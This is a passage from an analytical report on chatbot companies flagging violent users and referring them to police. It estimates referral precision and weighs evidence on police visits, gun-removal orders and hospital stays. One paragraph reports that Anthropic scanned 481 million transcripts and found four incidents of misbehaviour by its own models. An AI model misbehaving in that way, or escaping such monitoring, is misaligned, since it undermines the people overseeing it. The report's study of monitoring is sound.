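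The 3% rate came from a small Qwen model that put only 53% of all the conversations into the right category, compared with 83% for GPT-5.4. A detector can always achieve a low false-positive rate by labeling almost everything harmless.

These error rates are probably too high for ordinary conversations. The researchers started with nearly 44,000 snippets and chose the test set from those that at least four of six screening models had labelled unsafe, so at least four of the models had already mislabelled each harmless conversation in it. The exact rates may also be unreliable, because this selection rule implies an average false-positive rate of at least 67% for the six screening models, but the published rates average 45%, perhaps because each model gave both a verdict and a category. The models were also used to detect bad behaviour by the chatbot, such as manipulation, rather than a user's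 plan to hurt someone.

Error rates are much lower on text that is easy to classify. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests a detector that tracks how a language model processes a prompt, layer by layer. Across seven sets of harmless prompts, the detector's false alarm rate averaged less than 1.5%. The rate was zero on programming and school mathematics problems and up to 6% on a set of general instructions. Mathematics problems are easy to tell apart from plans for a murder, so this result doesn't show how the detector would perform on a crime novel.

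Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, came closer to the right question, though with small models that are now old. They had 915 threatening texts and mixed them with 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 harmless ones. For Llama-2, a model from Meta, the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, dropped from 93% to 81% when the number of harmless texts rose from 1,000 to 5,000. The published scores make it possible to work out the counts behind this:

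| Test for Llama-2 | Threats detected | Harmless texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| About equal numbers | 84 of 93 | 4 of 99 | 95% |
| About five harmless texts per threat | 70 of 93 | 9 of 499 | 89% |

The second version of the model had a lower false-positive rate than the first, 1.8% against 4.0%, but its precision fell because there were more harmless texts to flag and it missed more threats. Five harmless texts per threat is also far fewer than in real traffic. If one text in 10,000 were a threat and the second version had the same error rates, its precision would be about 0.4%.

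*Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, a 2025 paper, similarly warns that catching every extremist quotation would bring "a high proportion of false positives". Its detector recognised 81% of quotations labelled extremist when distinguishing them from neutral ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91.

OpenAI has tested ChatGPT on conversations written to imitate dangerous situations, including some in which a user might harm others. After an update in May 2026, the share of safe responses in these cases improved by 16% within long conversations and by 52% across several conversations, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). The company reported neither the starting share nor a false-positive rate. It found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the added safety information.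 This result is reassuring about everyday conversations, but it does not measure how the model treats harmless people who write about violence.

None of the test sets described here contained violent or threatening text in realistic proportions. One reason is that such conversations are so rare that they are hard to detect and measure, as OpenAI said of mental health emergencies in 2025. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) had a much better design, using 20,000 real conversations with a therapy chatbot called Ash, but it looked for suicide and self-harm. Researchers would need a chatbot company's cooperation to do the same for violence.

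Anthropic has done a search of realistic size for a different kind of rare event, misbehavior by its own models. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, and the search found four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is one incident for every 2.3 million flags. This ratio was acceptable because Anthropic's models could examine the flagged transcripts and a wrong flag harmed nobody. No company could have people read the private conversations of millions of users to find four dangerous people.

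Most of these tests also count errors per text or conversation, while a referral is about a person. If a detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless messages and its errors are independent, a user who sends 3,000 harmless messages a year has a 26% chance of at least one false flag. A detector with a low error rate per message can therefore wrongly flag many people, especially heavy users.

### Estimating the precision of referrals

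These tests measure automated flags, but OpenAI's reviewers and investigators discard nearly all of those before anything reaches the police. At the third quarter's pace, the company makes about 800 referrals a year, fewer than one per million users. A selection that narrow could in principle be very precise. The estimates below therefore give the number of those 800 referrals that could be correct under each of three definitions. They assume that OpenAI has a billion users, that each referral is about a different person, and that the third quarter was typical of the year.

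A correct referral could mean that the person:

- would have carried out a mass attack within a year if nobody had intervened
- would have committed serious violence within a year, meaning an attack that kills someone or puts them in hospital, or a real attempt at one
- posed a concern that trained assessors confirm once they have seen the conversation and what the local police know

Even if ten of the 800 users referred were future mass attackers, precision would be only 1.25%. Reaching 50% would require 400. At the American rate of active shootings in 2017, a billion users would include about 120 attackers a year. Even if OpenAI referred all of them, precision would be 15%. The FBI counted about twice as many shootings in 2021, which would raise precision to about 30%.

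The real number referred must be much lower, since many attackers never describe their plans to a chatbot and reviewers will miss some who do. Little evidence exists for either share, so the following figures are guesses, chosen to cover a wide range:

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who will carry out a mass attack within a year | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| Share who reveal it to ChatGPT | 10% | 20% | 33% |
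| Share of those whom OpenAI refers in time | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Future mass attackers among 800 referrals | 0.3 | 2.4 | 10 |
| Precision | 0.04% | 0.3% | 1.25% |

The high column is probably too high. It applies the 2017 American rate to users all over the world, although such shootings are unusually common in the United States. It also implies that 30 mass attackers a year reveal their plans to ChatGPT without being referred. Far fewer such cases have become public, even though police and reporters look through attackers' accounts afterwards. However, FBI researchers found that 56% of shooters had leaked their intent to somebody, so it is not absurd to suppose that a third would tell a chatbot, particularly as people come to use chatbots as diaries.

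The numbers are too low for OpenAI's promised data to settle the matter. In the middle column, a half-year's referrals would include 1.2 future mass attackers on average, and about 30% of half-years would include none.

**Serious violence within a year**

Far more people commit serious assaults than mass attacks, so the number of dangerous users no longer limits precision. Precision depends instead on what share of people who state an intention to hurt someone go on to try. No study has followed people referred by a chatbot company, but two groups described earlier are somewhat similar.

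Of the Australians whose main offence was a threat to kill and who avoided prison, 33% were convicted of violence within the next ten years, or about 4% a year if spread evenly. The rate may well be higher in the first year, but many of the convictions were probably for assaults that put nobody in hospital. In Florida's schools, students tried to carry out 34% of the threats that teams had rated very serious, but the schools recorded a serious injury in only 0.6% of those cases. Both comparisons suggest that the precision of AI companies' referrals would be in the low single digits, in percent.

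The people OpenAI refers should be more dangerous than that, because the company looks for a risk that is imminent as well as credible. Some will be like the Florida analyst, who was already stalking the woman he threatened, but others will be boasting about guns they don't own. A range of 2% to 20% seems reasonable, with a middle guess of about 7%, or 56 of the 800 people.

The records of other warning systems are a starting point for estimating how often assessors would confirm the concern behind an AI company's referral. British panels adopted 27% of Prevent reports about people fascinated by extreme violence, school officials in Lawrence found a real issue in just over a third of software alerts, and German police considered about half of the abuse-image reports legally relevant. Those reports came from software, or from teachers and others who are not specialists. OpenAI's referrals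 have already passed trained reviewers and an investigation, so assessors would probably confirm a larger share of them.

Police made an arrest in three of the four known cases, but journalists hear about arrests much more often than about visits that came to nothing, so a precision estimate of 75% is more likely to be too high than too low. Assessors may also defer to a company that has told them a threat is credible, which would raise the measured precision without making the referrals better. A range of 40% to 85% seems fair, with a middle guess of 65%.

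| Definition of a correct referral | Range | Middle guess | People among 800 (middle guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have carried out a mass attack | 0.04% to 1.25% | 0.3% | 2 |
| Would have committed serious violence within a year | 2% to 20% | 7% | 56 |
| Trained assessors confirm a concern | 40% to 85% | 65% | 520 |

The same 800 referrals could therefore be mostly right or almost entirely wrong, depending on the definition.

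The first row's range is the most certain, because it depends mainly on how rare mass attacks are. Its upper end would change only if OpenAI's referrals included many more future mass attackers than seems plausible. The other two rows are based on comparisons with students, convicted offenders and people reported to Prevent, and outcome data could change them a great deal. Even following up a random 200 of the people OpenAI referred would help. If assessors had confirmed a concern about 130 of them, the share among everyone it referred would probably be between about 58% and 72%.

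A referral system with high precision could still miss most attackers. In the middle column of the mass-attack table, OpenAI refers 2.4 of 60 attackers, a sensitivity of 4%. It could raise its precision by referring only the most blatant cases, but it would then miss even more.

### What would raise or lower precision

*Longer histories.* One violent passage could be fiction, but that explanation is less likely when a user returns to the same real person for weeks and moves from expressing anger to discussing times and places. OpenAI now has a model write short safety notes about earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can take into account when a later request looks innocent on its own. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. That is adequate for choosing a gentler reply, but a reviewer considering a referral should read the original messages.

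Reviewers who search three years of a user's messages for signs of danger will find more of them than reviewers who read one week, even if the user is harmless. The extra history raises precision only if reviewers also count evidence that the user is harmless, such as 40 finished chapters of a thriller.

Linking a user's accounts could turn two weak signs into a strong one, for example if the user writes a story about a shooting on one account and asks about a real school's timetable on another. It would also help OpenAI recognise someone it has already banned, which it failed to do with the Tumbler Ridge attacker. But the company might link the wrong accounts, for example when a family shares a computer, and attribute a teenager's novel and a parent's questions about rifles to the same person.

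Information from outside the chat probably has the greatest potential to make referrals more precise. Suppose a referred user has a 7% chance of committing serious violence, and the police discover that he has already sent threats to the intended victim. If such threats are five times as common among people who go on to attack as among those who don't, his chance rises to about 27%. Equally strong evidence would raise a 0.3% chance of a mass attack to only about 1.5%.

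In the Florida analyst's case, this kind of evidence led to a better-founded arrest, but the detectives found it after the referral, so the company had to decide based on the chats alone. Outside information can improve the precision of referrals only if it reaches the company before it decides, or if the police later tell the company which referrals were useful.

*Broader criteria.* Companies are under pressure to refer more people, particularly while OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits over an attack it did not report. The clearest cases are presumably already among the 800, so further referrals will tend to be weaker. If OpenAI doubled the number to 1,600 and found one more future mass attacker beyond the ten in the high column, precision would drop from 1.25% to 0.7%. The extra referrals might still be worthwhile, but OpenAI would also be referring 799 more people to the police who were not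 going to carry out a mass attack.

*Users who hide their intentions.* The Florida woman apparently did not know that Anthropic's employees could read her chats, but each publicised arrest makes such ignorance less common. People with serious plans have the strongest reason to keep quiet, call everything fiction or switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can read the conversation. Jokers and people in acute distress have less reason to be careful, or are less able to be. Referrals could therefore become less precise even if the detectors improved.

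OpenAI's newest safeguards could have a similar effect. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly, according to Constantin's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026). This may well prevent some harm, since the chatbot stops reinforcing the fixation. But reviewers will also have less to read, and they won't see whether a user who sent ten angry messages would have gone on to describe a plan or to apologize.

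## What interventions do to the people flagged

Referring people to the police can be justified even if most of them would never have hurt anyone, as long as the police do a lot of good in the few dangerous cases and little harm in the others. Most of the evidence on these benefits and harms comes from older interventions that a referral could lead to, such as court orders to remove guns and compulsory hospital stays. Much of it is weak because researchers can rarely find out what would have happened without the intervention.

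### Court orders that remove guns

As of May 2024, judges in 21 American states and the District of Columbia could order a person who seemed dangerous to hand over their guns. These extreme risk protection orders, or red flag orders, are civil, so the person need not have committed a crime. A judge can issue a temporary order without hearing from the person but must then hold a hearing, usually within a month. Most orders last no more than a year. The police file most of the applications, so a chatbot company's referral to the police could easily lead to one.

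Swanson, Zeoli and colleagues (2024), in *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States*, traced 4,583 people who had received such orders. Over about two years, 45 of them killed themselves, 20 with a gun. The researchers then estimated how many would have died without the orders:

1. About 2% of people who deliberately overdose die, so one fatal overdose suggests about 50 attempts. Applying this reasoning to each method gave about 800 attempts without a gun.
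2. They assumed that 39% of those attempts would have involved a gun if the person had still had one. Guns kill in about 90% of attempts, so deaths would have risen to 315.
3. The difference came to 269 lives, or one for every 17 orders.

A newer estimate is that only 28% of male gun owners who attempt suicide use a gun, which gives one life saved for every 23 orders. When the application for an order mentioned suicide, the result was one life saved for every 13 orders under the older estimate and one for every 18 under the newer one.

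This study had no comparison group, and its result depends heavily on a few deaths. Under the 39% assumption, a single fatal overdose adds about 17 to the estimated number of lives saved. The calculation also gives a positive number of lives saved whenever anyone who received an order dies by a less lethal method than a gun, so it could not have shown that the orders don't work. Better evidence for the orders is that guns accounted for 44% of the suicides in this group, compared with about 70% among men in the five states with the highest gun ownership.

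Swanson and colleagues describe a study that compared Connecticut and Indiana, which had gun-removal laws, with combinations of states that did not. It linked the laws to falls in gun suicides of 13.7% in Connecticut and 7.5% in Indiana. A similar study of San Diego County found no significant effect on suicide or violent crime, but courts there had issued only 355 orders in four years. If every 17 orders prevented one suicide, those orders would have prevented about 21, too few to detect among the roughly 1,500 suicides expected in that time in a county of 2.6 million people at the national rate. Gun-removal orders probably prevent some suicides, but nobody can say with much confidence how many.

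The evidence on mass shootings is much weaker. Wintemute, Pear and Schleimer (2019) described 21 Californian cases in *Extreme Risk Protection Orders Intended to Prevent Mass Shootings*. They searched news reports for the people's names and found that none of the threatened shootings had happened by August 2019, according to Medical Xpress' *Case studies suggest that 'red flag' laws play a role in preventing* (2019). Wintemute told Time that he could not prove the orders were the reason. If each of the 21 people had a 5% chance of attacking and the orders did nothing, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of no attacks.

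*Extreme risk protection orders assist in preventing mass shooting events, study shows* (Barnes, 2022) reports on a later study of more than 6,500 cases, which found that over 10% of applications for these orders responded to threats of a mass shooting or similar attack. That is more than 650 threats in a country with a few dozen active shootings a year, so most of these people would probably not have carried out an attack. Taking their guns for a year may still have been reasonable, since they could get the guns back afterward.

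### Police visits

The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2018) reports that by late 2018 Crisis Text Line, a text-message counselling service, had sent police and other responders to people's homes more than 11,500 times. Neither this figure nor Facebook's count of the people it helped to reach includes what happened after responders arrived. Marks (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction*, asked Facebook about these outcomes, and a spokeswoman replied that most of the time the company did not know them because responders usually keep them confidential.

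Marks, a law professor, describes several police visits that went badly. In January 2018 police went to the home of John Albers, an American high school student, after a caller said he had threatened suicide on a video call. The police say a vehicle came out of the garage towards an officer. The officer fired 13 shots into it and killed Albers. His mother says he was just backing her minivan out. Four months later, people who had seen worrying tweets by Chelsea Manning, a former army intelligence analyst, called the police. Three officers entered her flat with guns drawn and a fourth pointed a Taser.

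Unlike those two visits, one in Ohio started with a company's alert. Facebook told the police that a woman might be suicidal. She denied it, and the officers said they would take her to hospital against her will if she refused to go.

These cases show what can happen but not how often, because Marks was looking for visits that went wrong. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* cites a count showing that American police killed 1,362 people with mental health problems between 2015 and August 2020, or 23% of all police killings. That count covers every kind of encounter, and calculating a risk would also require the number of encounters that ended peacefully.

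Even a small risk matters if a company makes enough reports. If one police visit in 10,000 ended in a death, OpenAI's reports, at about 800 referrals a year, would lead to a death roughly once every 12 years. Sending the police to the million users flagged in the earlier invented example would lead to about 100 deaths. The risk may be higher when the report is about violence, since officers arrive expecting an armed and hostile person.

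The harm a visit can do also varies by country. When Marks was writing, attempted suicide was a crime in Singapore, punishable by up to a year in prison, and Facebook was using its system almost everywhere outside the European Union. A company that applies one threshold worldwide could expose some users to prosecution for the distress that prompted the alert.

A visit also does more good if the police know how to respond to the report. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) cites a survey of police in Michigan and North Carolina from 1998 and 1999. In that survey, 45% of stations had received at least one warning from a therapist about a dangerous patient, but only 24% of officers said their station had a specific policy on warning potential victims.

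### Compulsory hospital stays

Police often take people in distress to hospital, and in Connecticut they took 55% of those who received gun-removal orders. Swanson and colleagues see these hospital visits as a chance to get people into treatment, but a recent study suggests that a compulsory hospital stay can make some patients more dangerous.

Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied patients in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Someone brought to an emergency department for a possible compulsory stay usually sees whichever doctor is free next. Some doctors detain about 64% of these patients and others about 93%. Since chance largely determines who sees which doctor, doctors who detain more often should have similar patients to those who detain less often, and later differences between the two groups of patients should reflect the effect of being detained.

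This comparison applies only to patients whom some doctors would detain and others would release, about 43% of the total. In the three months after the examination, detention raised these patients' chance of being charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%, and their chance of dying by suicide or overdose from 1.1% to 2.1%.

The researchers suggest that detention disrupts people's lives. Their earnings fell, and more of them used homeless shelters for the first time. They were not noticeably more likely to take their medication or attend outpatient treatment afterwards.

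The design is much stronger than a simple comparison of detained and released patients, because those groups differ in how ill they are. But it relies on the assumption that the doctor affects later outcomes only through the decision to detain. The findings are also preliminary, come from one county, and don't cover patients whom every doctor would detain.

*A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a summary on the New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics, also includes a reply to a critical reader, which confirms that the study found no significant effect on crime as a whole. The effect was not significant for people reported by the police either, but there were too few of them to tell whether there was one. That group matters most here because a chatbot company's referral would reach a hospital through the police.

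### Arrest and school exclusion

Police can arrest someone for a threat even if they find no weapon or plan. An arrest may protect an intended victim immediately, but it can be very hard on someone who was not dangerous. Police arrested the 13-year-old in Tennessee whose joke set off her school's monitoring software. According to Lurye's Associated Press investigation, her mother says that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court then put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required her to have a psychological evaluation.

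If losing work and housing explains the harm in Allegheny County, time in jail could do similar damage, though this is only a guess because Emanuel and colleagues did not study jail. Dropping a case does not restore a lost job or make classmates forget an arrest.

Schools can also suspend or expel a student who makes a threat. This keeps the student out of the building for a while, but teachers can no longer watch the student for changes in behaviour, and an expelled student can come back with a weapon. Threat assessment is partly meant to avoid unnecessary suspensions and expulsions.

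In a randomised trial published in 2012, Cornell and two colleagues compared Virginia schools assigned to use his threat assessment guidelines with a control group, 40 schools in all. Students who made threats in the schools using the guidelines were more likely to receive counselling and less likely to receive a long suspension or a transfer to another school. The trial is good evidence that threat assessment reduces the harm false alarms cause. It did not show that the guidelines prevent serious violence, which is too rare to measure in 40 schools. The much larger Florida study recorded violence but had no comparison group.

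### When people stop confiding

If users learn that a chatbot company may report them, some will stop telling the chatbot about violent thoughts. The company then cannot detect the danger, and the chatbot cannot try to calm those users. Therapists have faced this problem since California's *Tarasoff* ruling on their duty to protect potential victims. Other states later adopted similar rules, some requiring therapists to act and others only allowing them to break confidentiality.

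Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, tested whether these rules changed the number of homicides. Using data from 1981 to 2003, he compared each state's homicide rate before and after it adopted a duty, and used the other states to account for national trends. For example, if homicides had fallen by 10% in states whose law stayed the same but by only 5% in a state that had just introduced a duty, he would have attributed the difference to the duty. He also adjusted for unemployment, police spending, drug use and other differences, and allowed each state its own long-term trend.

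Edwards found that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%, or roughly four more deaths a year per million people. Laws that only allowed a warning had no significant effect. The published version, *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014), gives the same 5%.

Several checks support this result. The increase was larger when he left out killings by strangers, as expected if the laws caused it, because they concern identifiable victims. The duties had almost no measurable effect on manslaughter, robbery or theft, so he was probably not picking up a general rise in crime. Laws due to take effect two years later did not predict current homicides, which is evidence against rising homicides having prompted the laws.

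Edwards suggests that patients hid violent thoughts or avoided therapy, and that therapists avoided risky patients or asked them fewer questions, but he says he cannot tell which of these happened. In one survey he cites, 60% of therapists thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information, but he notes that therapists have reason to exaggerate the harm from a law that exposes them to lawsuits.

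There are good reasons to doubt the 5% figure:

- **It is very large.** Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. For that group to account for the whole increase in America, they would have to kill 50% more often. The duty could also have kept many other people out of treatment, but he has no direct evidence of that.
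- **Therapists often don't know the law.** Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 76% of psychologists chose the wrong description of their own state's duty. Many believed it was broader than it was. If therapists in states with voluntary rules also thought they had to warn, it is hard to see why only mandatory duties would raise homicides.
- **Researchers classify the states differently.** Edwards counted 33 states as having a mandatory duty, while an earlier review counted 27. They disagreed about states such as Alabama and Georgia, where courts had only hinted at a duty.
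- **The timing is awkward.** Of the 32 mandatory states in his 2011 list, 18 adopted their duty between 1985 and 1991, when crack cocaine was contributing to killings in many cities. Edwards tried to adjust for this but had no consistent measure of crack use for the whole period.

The study makes it plausible that compulsory reporting can backfire, but it does not establish how often. It also concerns a rule that applied to every therapist in a state, so it is weak evidence against voluntary reports in a few extreme cases.

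The effect of a warning may also depend on whether the therapist discusses it with the patient first. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which therapists reported that warnings they had discussed beforehand had a good effect or none on their relationship with the patient, while warnings they had not discussed damaged it. California's law now lets a therapist choose another form of protection if a warning might make the patient more dangerous, according to *No duty to warn in California (2014)*. A chatbot company can't easily discuss a police referral with the user beforehand, since a person with a real plan might hide the evidence or attack sooner. But it can tell all its users clearly under what circumstances it contacts the police.

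Chatbot companies could measure the loss of trust themselves. After a widely reported arrest, they could check whether users in that country mention violent thoughts less often than users elsewhere. They would still have to work out whether the missing messages would have come from people who needed help or from people who were joking.

### Milder interventions

Gregory Simon, who studies suicide, compares a false alarm from a suicide-prediction algorithm to one from a car's blind-spot warning. The driver waits before changing lanes and loses very little. Marks accepts this comparison for "soft-touch" interventions such as suggesting a counselling service, but not for "firm-hand" ones such as a police visit. In the slides *Medical Versus Social AI Based Suicide Prediction*, he recommends that companies use only soft-touch interventions.

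That is a sensible default for suicide, but it is too strict for violence. If a user has named a victim and appears to have a gun, giving the user a helpline number may not protect the victim, who has no say in whether the user calls it.

No trial seems to have tested whether a de-escalating reply, a helpline suggestion or a message to a trusted contact makes a potentially violent chatbot user less likely to hurt anyone. OpenAI's published tests measure whether ChatGPT's replies are safe, not how they affect what users do. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT suggested hundreds of times that the Tumbler Ridge attacker seek professional help. Her case shows that such replies can fail, but not how often, because users they calmed would never have come to public attention.

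A company could easily set up a trial by randomly giving flagged users one of two kinds of reply. If 1% of flagged users would seriously hurt someone within a year and the better reply prevented a fifth of those attacks, the trial would need about 35,000 people in each group. A large chatbot company could find that many, but would struggle to learn which of them had become violent. It could count later violent messages instead, although a reply that only led users to stop mentioning violence would then look like a success.

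Milder interventions can also do harm. A helpline may send the police, as Crisis Text Line has done thousands of times. A message to a parent could put a teenager in danger if the parent is violent, and violent thoughts are especially common among teenagers who have been mistreated. Letting users choose the contact in advance reduces this risk, but someone planning an attack may not choose anyone.

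Encouraging people to give up their guns voluntarily for a while is a promising option. Swanson and colleagues recommend this for suicidal patients, who could store their guns safely at home or elsewhere. A chatbot could suggest that a user ask a friend to keep their guns. A harmless user would lose almost nothing by hearing this, and someone in a crisis might welcome it.

| Intervention | Evidence of benefit | Evidence of harm | Can it be undone? |
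|---|---|---|---|
| De-escalating reply or helpline suggestion | No known trial with violence as the outcome | Little measured; a helpline may send the police | A reply, yes; a police visit, no |
| Message to a parent or trusted contact | No known trial with violence as the outcome | Could endanger someone whose contact is violent | No, the contact already knows |
| School threat assessment | Randomised trial: more counselling and fewer long suspensions; effect on serious violence unknown | Little measured | Mostly |
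| Gun-removal order | Probably prevents some suicides; 21 mass-shooting cases without a comparison group | Loss of guns, sometimes before a hearing; may lead to a hospital stay | Usually, within a year |
| Police visit | Some people reached in a crisis; outcomes mostly unknown | Shootings and forced hospital visits; rate unknown | Not if someone is hurt |
| Compulsory hospital stay | Unclear for the most serious cases | More violent-crime charges and deaths among judgement-call patients in one county | The stay ends, but lost work or housing may not return |
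| Arrest for words alone | May protect a named victim immediately; longer-term effect unclear | Detention, a criminal record, disrupted school or work | Only partly |
| Mandatory duty to warn | Some victims may receive a warning in time | About 5% more homicides in one study, with serious doubts about the figure | The law can change, but trust may take longer to recover |

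## Setting thresholds before the outcome is known

A company that waits until after an attack to decide how much evidence justifies intervening will probably conclude that whatever evidence it had was enough. It can avoid this by setting a threshold for each intervention in advance. The threshold can be a probability of harm above which the company acts, or a list of criteria that stands in for that probability. The right threshold depends on how much the intervention helps potential victims and how much it hurts people who were never dangerous.

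### A formula for the threshold

Suppose that a user will kill or seriously injure someone with probability p if nobody intervenes. Let B be the benefit of intervening with a user who would have attacked, averaged over the times when the intervention works and the times when it fails. Let C be the harm of intervening with a user who would not have attacked. The expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × C, so the company should intervene when

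p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C ÷ (C + B)

Only the ratio of B to C matters, so any unit will do. In the table, one unit is the annoyance of an irrelevant helpline suggestion, and preventing an attack is worth ten million units. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Intervention | Share of attacks it prevents | B | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-escalating reply | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% |
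| Police referral | 10% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Compulsory hospital stay | 20% | 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 9% |

The reply prevents only a hundredth as many attacks as the referral, but its threshold is a hundred times lower because it does almost no harm to a user who poses no threat. If one police visit in 10,000 ended in a death, and a death counted as much as an attack, that risk alone would account for 1,000 of the referral's 10,000 units of harm. There is little evidence for the value of B for any intervention in the table. If compulsory hospital stays make some patients more violent, as the study of Allegheny County suggests, B could be negative for those patients, in which case no probability of violence would justify a stay.

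The formula compares each intervention with doing nothing, but a milder option is often available. A company would not order a hospital stay itself, though its referral could lead to one. In the table, a hospital stay is better than doing nothing if the probability that the person is dangerous is above 9%. Compared with a referral alone, it brings 1,000,000 more units of benefit if the person is dangerous and 190,000 more units of harm if not, so it is better than a referral only if that probability is above 16%.

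A referral can be right even when most of the people referred would not have seriously hurt anyone. The middle estimate for OpenAI's referrals was that about 7% of the people would have committed serious violence within a year, which is above a referral threshold of 1%. A critic would have to argue that police visits do more harm, or prevent less violence, than the table assumes.

However, a good average can include bad referrals. If half of 800 people had a 13.5% chance of serious violence and the other half had a 0.5% chance, the average would still be 7%, but 400 of the referrals would be below the threshold. So the company has to apply the threshold to its weakest cases.

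The threshold also depends on what the person might do. Preventing an attack that would kill ten people is worth far more than preventing a stabbing. If B is 1,000 times C, the threshold for a referral drops to 0.1%, and even the middle guess of 0.3% for mass attacks would exceed it.

### Choosing a cut-off on a score

Someone has to choose the cut-off for a scoring algorithm, however accurate the algorithm is. The *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022) makes this point about airport screening and watch lists.

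Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give a formula for the best one. In the terms used here, it is:

minimum likelihood ratio = odds against an attack × (C ÷ B)

In the invented example of a billion chatbot users, the odds against a planned lethal attack are 999,999 to 1. With the ratios in the table, a reply requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100, a referral about 10,000 and a hospital stay about 100,000. The machine's flag had a ratio of 900, enough for a reply. The machine and independent reviewers together reached 72,000, enough for a referral. Reviewers who reacted to the same cues as the machine raised the ratio only to 3,600, so a referral on their advice would do more harm than good.

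Because the formula includes the base rate, a cut-off that is right for one population can be badly wrong for another. Swets and colleagues describe how manufacturers set the cut-offs of early HIV tests for screening donated blood and kept them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Infection rates ranged from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the costs of errors were the same for both groups, the minimum likelihood ratio would be about 3,000 for the donors and about 1 for the clinic visitors. A chatbot company would make a similar mistake if it used the same cut-off to scan all its users and to assess accounts that a worried relative had reported.

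When the possible actions range from mild to severe, Swets and colleagues suggest setting two or three cut-offs at once. OpenAI has announced something similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. If a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, it will be more careful with information that could be misused.

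Restricting everyone who asks about a past attack amounts to a threshold of zero. Nearly all of these users are harmless, including historians and reporters, so the restriction makes sense only if they lose very little by it.

### Comparing systems with decision curves

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a method for comparing tests by their consequences in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It calculates a test's net benefit by counting the true positives and subtracting the false positives, scaled by the odds at the threshold:

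net benefit = true positives − false positives × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)

The usual version also divides by the number of people tested, which does not affect comparisons within one population.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains the scaling with a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This is a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In the example, 10 out of 100 men have a dangerous cancer. A test finds four of the cancers and wrongly flags nine of the other 90 men. Its net benefit is 4 − 9 × 1/9 = 3, which is as good as finding three cancers without any unnecessary biopsies.

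The next table does the same for the systems in the billion-user example. It uses the same three thresholds as the first table, although a planned lethal attack would justify lower ones. Never intervening would score zero.

| System (invented numbers) | Reply, 0.01% | Referral, 1% | Hospital stay, 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 800 | −9,100 | −99,100 |
| Machine, then reviewers who react to the same cues | 700 | −1,280 | −19,280 |
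| Machine, then reviewers with independent information | 719 | 620 | −280 |
| The same, then a check of outside records | 504 | 499 | 454 |

For calming replies, the machine does best alone, because reviewers miss some attackers and sparing a harmless user a helpline suggestion has little benefit. For referrals, the best system ends with the independent reviewers, whose precision is 6.7%. Checking outside records would raise precision to about 50% and spare about 9,500 harmless people a police visit, but it would also remove 216 attackers from the referrals. At a threshold of 1%, the harm of missing those attackers outweighs the benefit of sparing the harmless people.

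A decision curve plots net benefit across the thresholds a reasonable person might choose. Among these four systems, stopping at the independent reviewers has the highest net benefit for any threshold between about 0.02% and 2.2%. A company could therefore choose that system even if it can't decide whether its referral threshold should be 0.5% or 2%.

The table leaves out the harm that the checks do. Vickers and colleagues describe a correction based on the maximum number of people one would put through a perfect test to find one true case. If a company would let strangers read at most 100,000 private conversations to find one attacker, the harm of reading the million conversations the machine flagged would cancel out the benefit of finding ten attackers, and the score of 620 would fall to 610. If the limit were 2,000 conversations, the score would fall to about 120.

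Developers sometimes choose the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) distinguishes this kind of accuracy from usefulness. For the invented chatbot, the index gives equal weight to missing 10% of the 100 attackers and wrongly flagging 10% of the about 100 million harmless users.

A threshold also works only if the estimated probabilities are roughly right. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's estimates by ten. The area under the ROC curve would not change, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told 4% and might skip the biopsy. Similarly, if a language model rates a conversation eight out of ten for danger, that does not mean there is an 80% chance of violence. The company would have to follow up on conversations with that rating to learn what share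 preceded an attack.

### When reviewers or police run out of time

Reviewing the machine's million flags for five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 50 full-time reviewers. A large AI company can afford that, so a shortage of reviewers is mostly its own choice. But it cannot hire more police officers, and platforms' reports of abuse images have already shown that extra reports can make good ones harder to find.

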